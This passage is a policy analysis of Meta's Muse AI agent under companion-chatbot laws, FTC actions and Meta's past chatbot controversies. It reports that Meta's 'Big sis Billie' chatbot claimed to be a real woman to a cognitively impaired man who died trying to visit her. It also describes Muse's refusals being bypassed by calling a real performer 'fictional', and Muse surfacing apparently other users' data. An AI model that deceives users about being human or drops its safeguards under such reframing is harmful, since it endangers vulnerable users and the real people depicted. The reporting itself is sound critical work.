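New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, exactly a year before Meta released Muse's calls. The legislature passed it as part of a budget bill, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*. The definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* cover systems designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader, because New York's also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted.

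Muse keeps a history and sends messages first, but New York's definition concerns unprompted questions about emotions. That probably includes "Are you still nervous about the interview?" but not "Your flight has changed." New York also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed to improve efficiency. This helps Meta much more than California's exclusion for bots used *only* for productivity, because a product can have other uses besides its primary one. Muse therefore probably falls outside New York's law, though advertisements that present it as a character to spend time with weaken Meta's position.

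If the law applies, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires Meta to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Meta must also tell all users, including adults, in speech or writing that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice must come at the start of an interaction (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Few calls are likely to last three hours, so most users would receive only the first notice. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

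### Other states and the federal government

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, favours parental controls and transparency over age verification and bans. She warns that companies would struggle to follow different rules in every state. Her concern is reasonable, since even California's and New York's rules could apply to Muse differently. But a company can apply the strictest rule everywhere, and a spoken crisis referral would be a small burden for Meta.

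Many of those bills may never become law. For instance, a New York State bill to ban companion features that are unsafe for minors reached third reading, the stage before a final vote in one chamber, but may not have passed. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists Connecticut's SB 5 alongside the California and New York laws as a limit on companion platforms.

A federal executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funds from states with burdensome rules, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The firm notes that an executive order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress can. Companies still have to follow SB 243 unless a court or Congress intervenes.

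The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without deciding whether Muse is a companion. It can pursue companies for deceptive practices, so it could act against Meta if the promise to keep Muse conversations out of Meta's advertising systems proved false. Meta is also under an FTC order that followed earlier privacy violations and a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product, which should include Muse and its calls.

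In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Character.AI, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children, used personal data and made money from engagement. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* describes this as a study, and such orders don't accuse a company of breaking the law. It is unclear whether the study has led to any finding about Meta.

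A year later the FTC opened a broader investigation into AI safety, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) indicates that the investigation extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, but whether it includes Meta is unclear.

### The rules for Meta's earlier chatbots

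Meta's record with AI companions comes from products older than Muse. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta AI and characters made by users had engaged in sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. According to TechSpot, Zuckerberg at first resisted limiting companion bots to older teenagers, but Meta later barred registered teen accounts from using characters created by other people. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. It called the Journal's tests manufactured but made such conversations harder to produce.

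Zuckerberg reportedly asked why the companion bots couldn't use profile data, send messages first or start video calls. Muse now does something close to all three, although users have to connect their apps and start the calls themselves. Meta presents these features as parts of a useful agent, but Zuckerberg already wanted similar features for companions.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The document set out which answers were acceptable from Meta AI and from chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

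Meta confirmed that the document was real. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children were mistakes and conflicted with company policy. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them, but didn't change other passages that Reuters had questioned. The document doesn't show how often chatbots gave the answers it permitted, but it shows that a serious error survived review by several departments. This is relevant to Muse because Meta's current rules must pass similar reviews.

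Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded documents from Meta. Georgetown Law also reports that 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for decisions about children's safety.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On the same day, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta itself had created. It repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave an address in New York City.

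In March 2025, because of the messages, he packed a bag and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

A notice at the top of the conversation disclosed that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The character also had a blue tick beside its name, which Meta uses to confirm an account's identity. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the death or to explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real. It said only that Big sis Billie was not, and did not claim to be, Kendall Jenner, the model whose likeness an earlier version had used. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter found the character still suggesting in-person dates.

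The case shows a weakness in laws that rely on notices, although it doesn't involve Muse, an animated face or a spoken conversation. SB 243 would require a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, but it doesn't expressly forbid the chatbot from contradicting that notice. A voice agent could give the notice at the start of a call and, ten minutes later, tell a confused user that it was a real person. The better safeguard is for the agent to answer truthfully whenever someone asks if it is human, and outsiders could easily test this on Muse with different voices and avatars.

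### What Meta changed for teenagers

Two weeks after the Reuters reports, Meta announced interim limits on teenagers' use of its chatbots. It would train the chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or engage in potentially inappropriate romantic talk, and would restrict teenagers to a small group of characters. PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report* quoted a spokeswoman, Stephanie Otway, who called the limits "an extra precaution". "Extra" understates the problem, because the rules Meta had just deleted permitted some of that romantic talk.

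Child-safety groups considered the existing protections inadequate. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for families, found that Meta AI helped plan dangerous activities and dismissed genuine requests for help. It rated Meta's companions unsafe for anyone under 18. Its representative, Torney (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta AI and other chatbots posed unacceptable risks to children.

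Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. Internet Matters, a British child-safety group, says parents can turn off conversations with characters and see the general topics their children discuss with Meta AI, but not the exact questions. Meta also planned to alert parents if a child tried to discuss suicide or self-harm.

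In *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, Magid cautions against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. His organisation receives money from Meta, but the distinction is sound. Wongbandue's death and journalists' tests show that serious failures happened, but estimating how often they happen would require data that the companies hold.

All these controls apply to Meta AI and its characters. Muse's main protection for teenagers is its age limit, so a teenager who gets past it may be talking to a product designed for adults.

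### The comparison with Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk to millions of fictional characters, has faced the best-known lawsuits over companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months messaging a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as free speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage and let most of the case proceed.

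Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Two months later, the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. Mills counts five settled wrongful-death cases against companion platforms within 14 months, along with a €5 million privacy fine for Replika in Italy.

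Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and users' chat histories, and wanted the records without asking users for consent again. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. The buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

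Meta is in no danger of having to sell Muse this way, and its liability would be different because it restricts Muse to adults, while Character.AI served teenagers for years. But the lawsuits show that a company can face claims over a companion's conversations even without a companion law. Meta has already reached a much larger settlement over its older products. Gear Live (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle 29 states' claims about social media's harm to children.

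### What critics object to in Muse itself

On 13 November, TechRadar reported that child-safety campaigners and AI experts saw severe risks for children and teenagers in Muse and the Muse Charm. They objected to combining a cuddly design with always-on microphones and recording of the surroundings. The concern about microphones seems to apply more to the Charm than to the calls, which start only when the user taps an icon. The concern about the design is reasonable for both, because a furry mascot may attract children whom the terms exclude.

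Sexual conversations make that age limit more important. 林 reports that after a WIRED reporter got Muse to write explicit messages in October, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that adults could choose such conversations and that Meta didn't block what it called lawful adult behaviour. Creators who sell adult content on OnlyFans then complained that Meta restricted their Instagram accounts, a complaint that *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) also describes. Meta replied that a private conversation with an AI differs from promoting a service on a social network.

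That distinction is reasonable for an invented character, but less so when Muse imitates a real person. Cole describes how Muse refused to play Vanniall, an adult performer, as someone who never said no, and refused to infer her consent from her work. But calling the character "fictional" was enough to get around these refusals. Muse then created a version of Vanniall that was indistinguishable from the real one, and escalated the sexual scenario that followed.

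*Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the privacy group EPIC, points out that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, a duty that a program doesn't have. This matters for purchases on which Meta expects a commission. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents with access to personal data may behave in unexpected ways. Gear Live objects that Sentinel is a Meta program that checks another Meta program on Meta's servers, so users have to trust the company to enforce its rules against itself.

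Meta's employees have reported some of the most concrete problems. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), internal posts described messages about product orders, childcare requests and career advice that apparently belonged to other people. In November, one employee received two bank balances along with his usual fishing forecast, although he had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse. He feared the balances were someone else's.

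Muse could instead have invented the balances. Language models can make up precise sums, and the posts also describe Muse giving false information about purchases. Meta could check whether the same balances appeared in another user's data. If they did, separate virtual machines would not have prevented the leak, perhaps because the fault was in a system that many users share.

Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages on their way to the phone, but an app with permission to read notifications can still see a message when it appears in one. The posts Reuters describes concern messages, not calls. If Muse gave a reminder like that aloud on a loudspeaker, everyone in the room could hear it.
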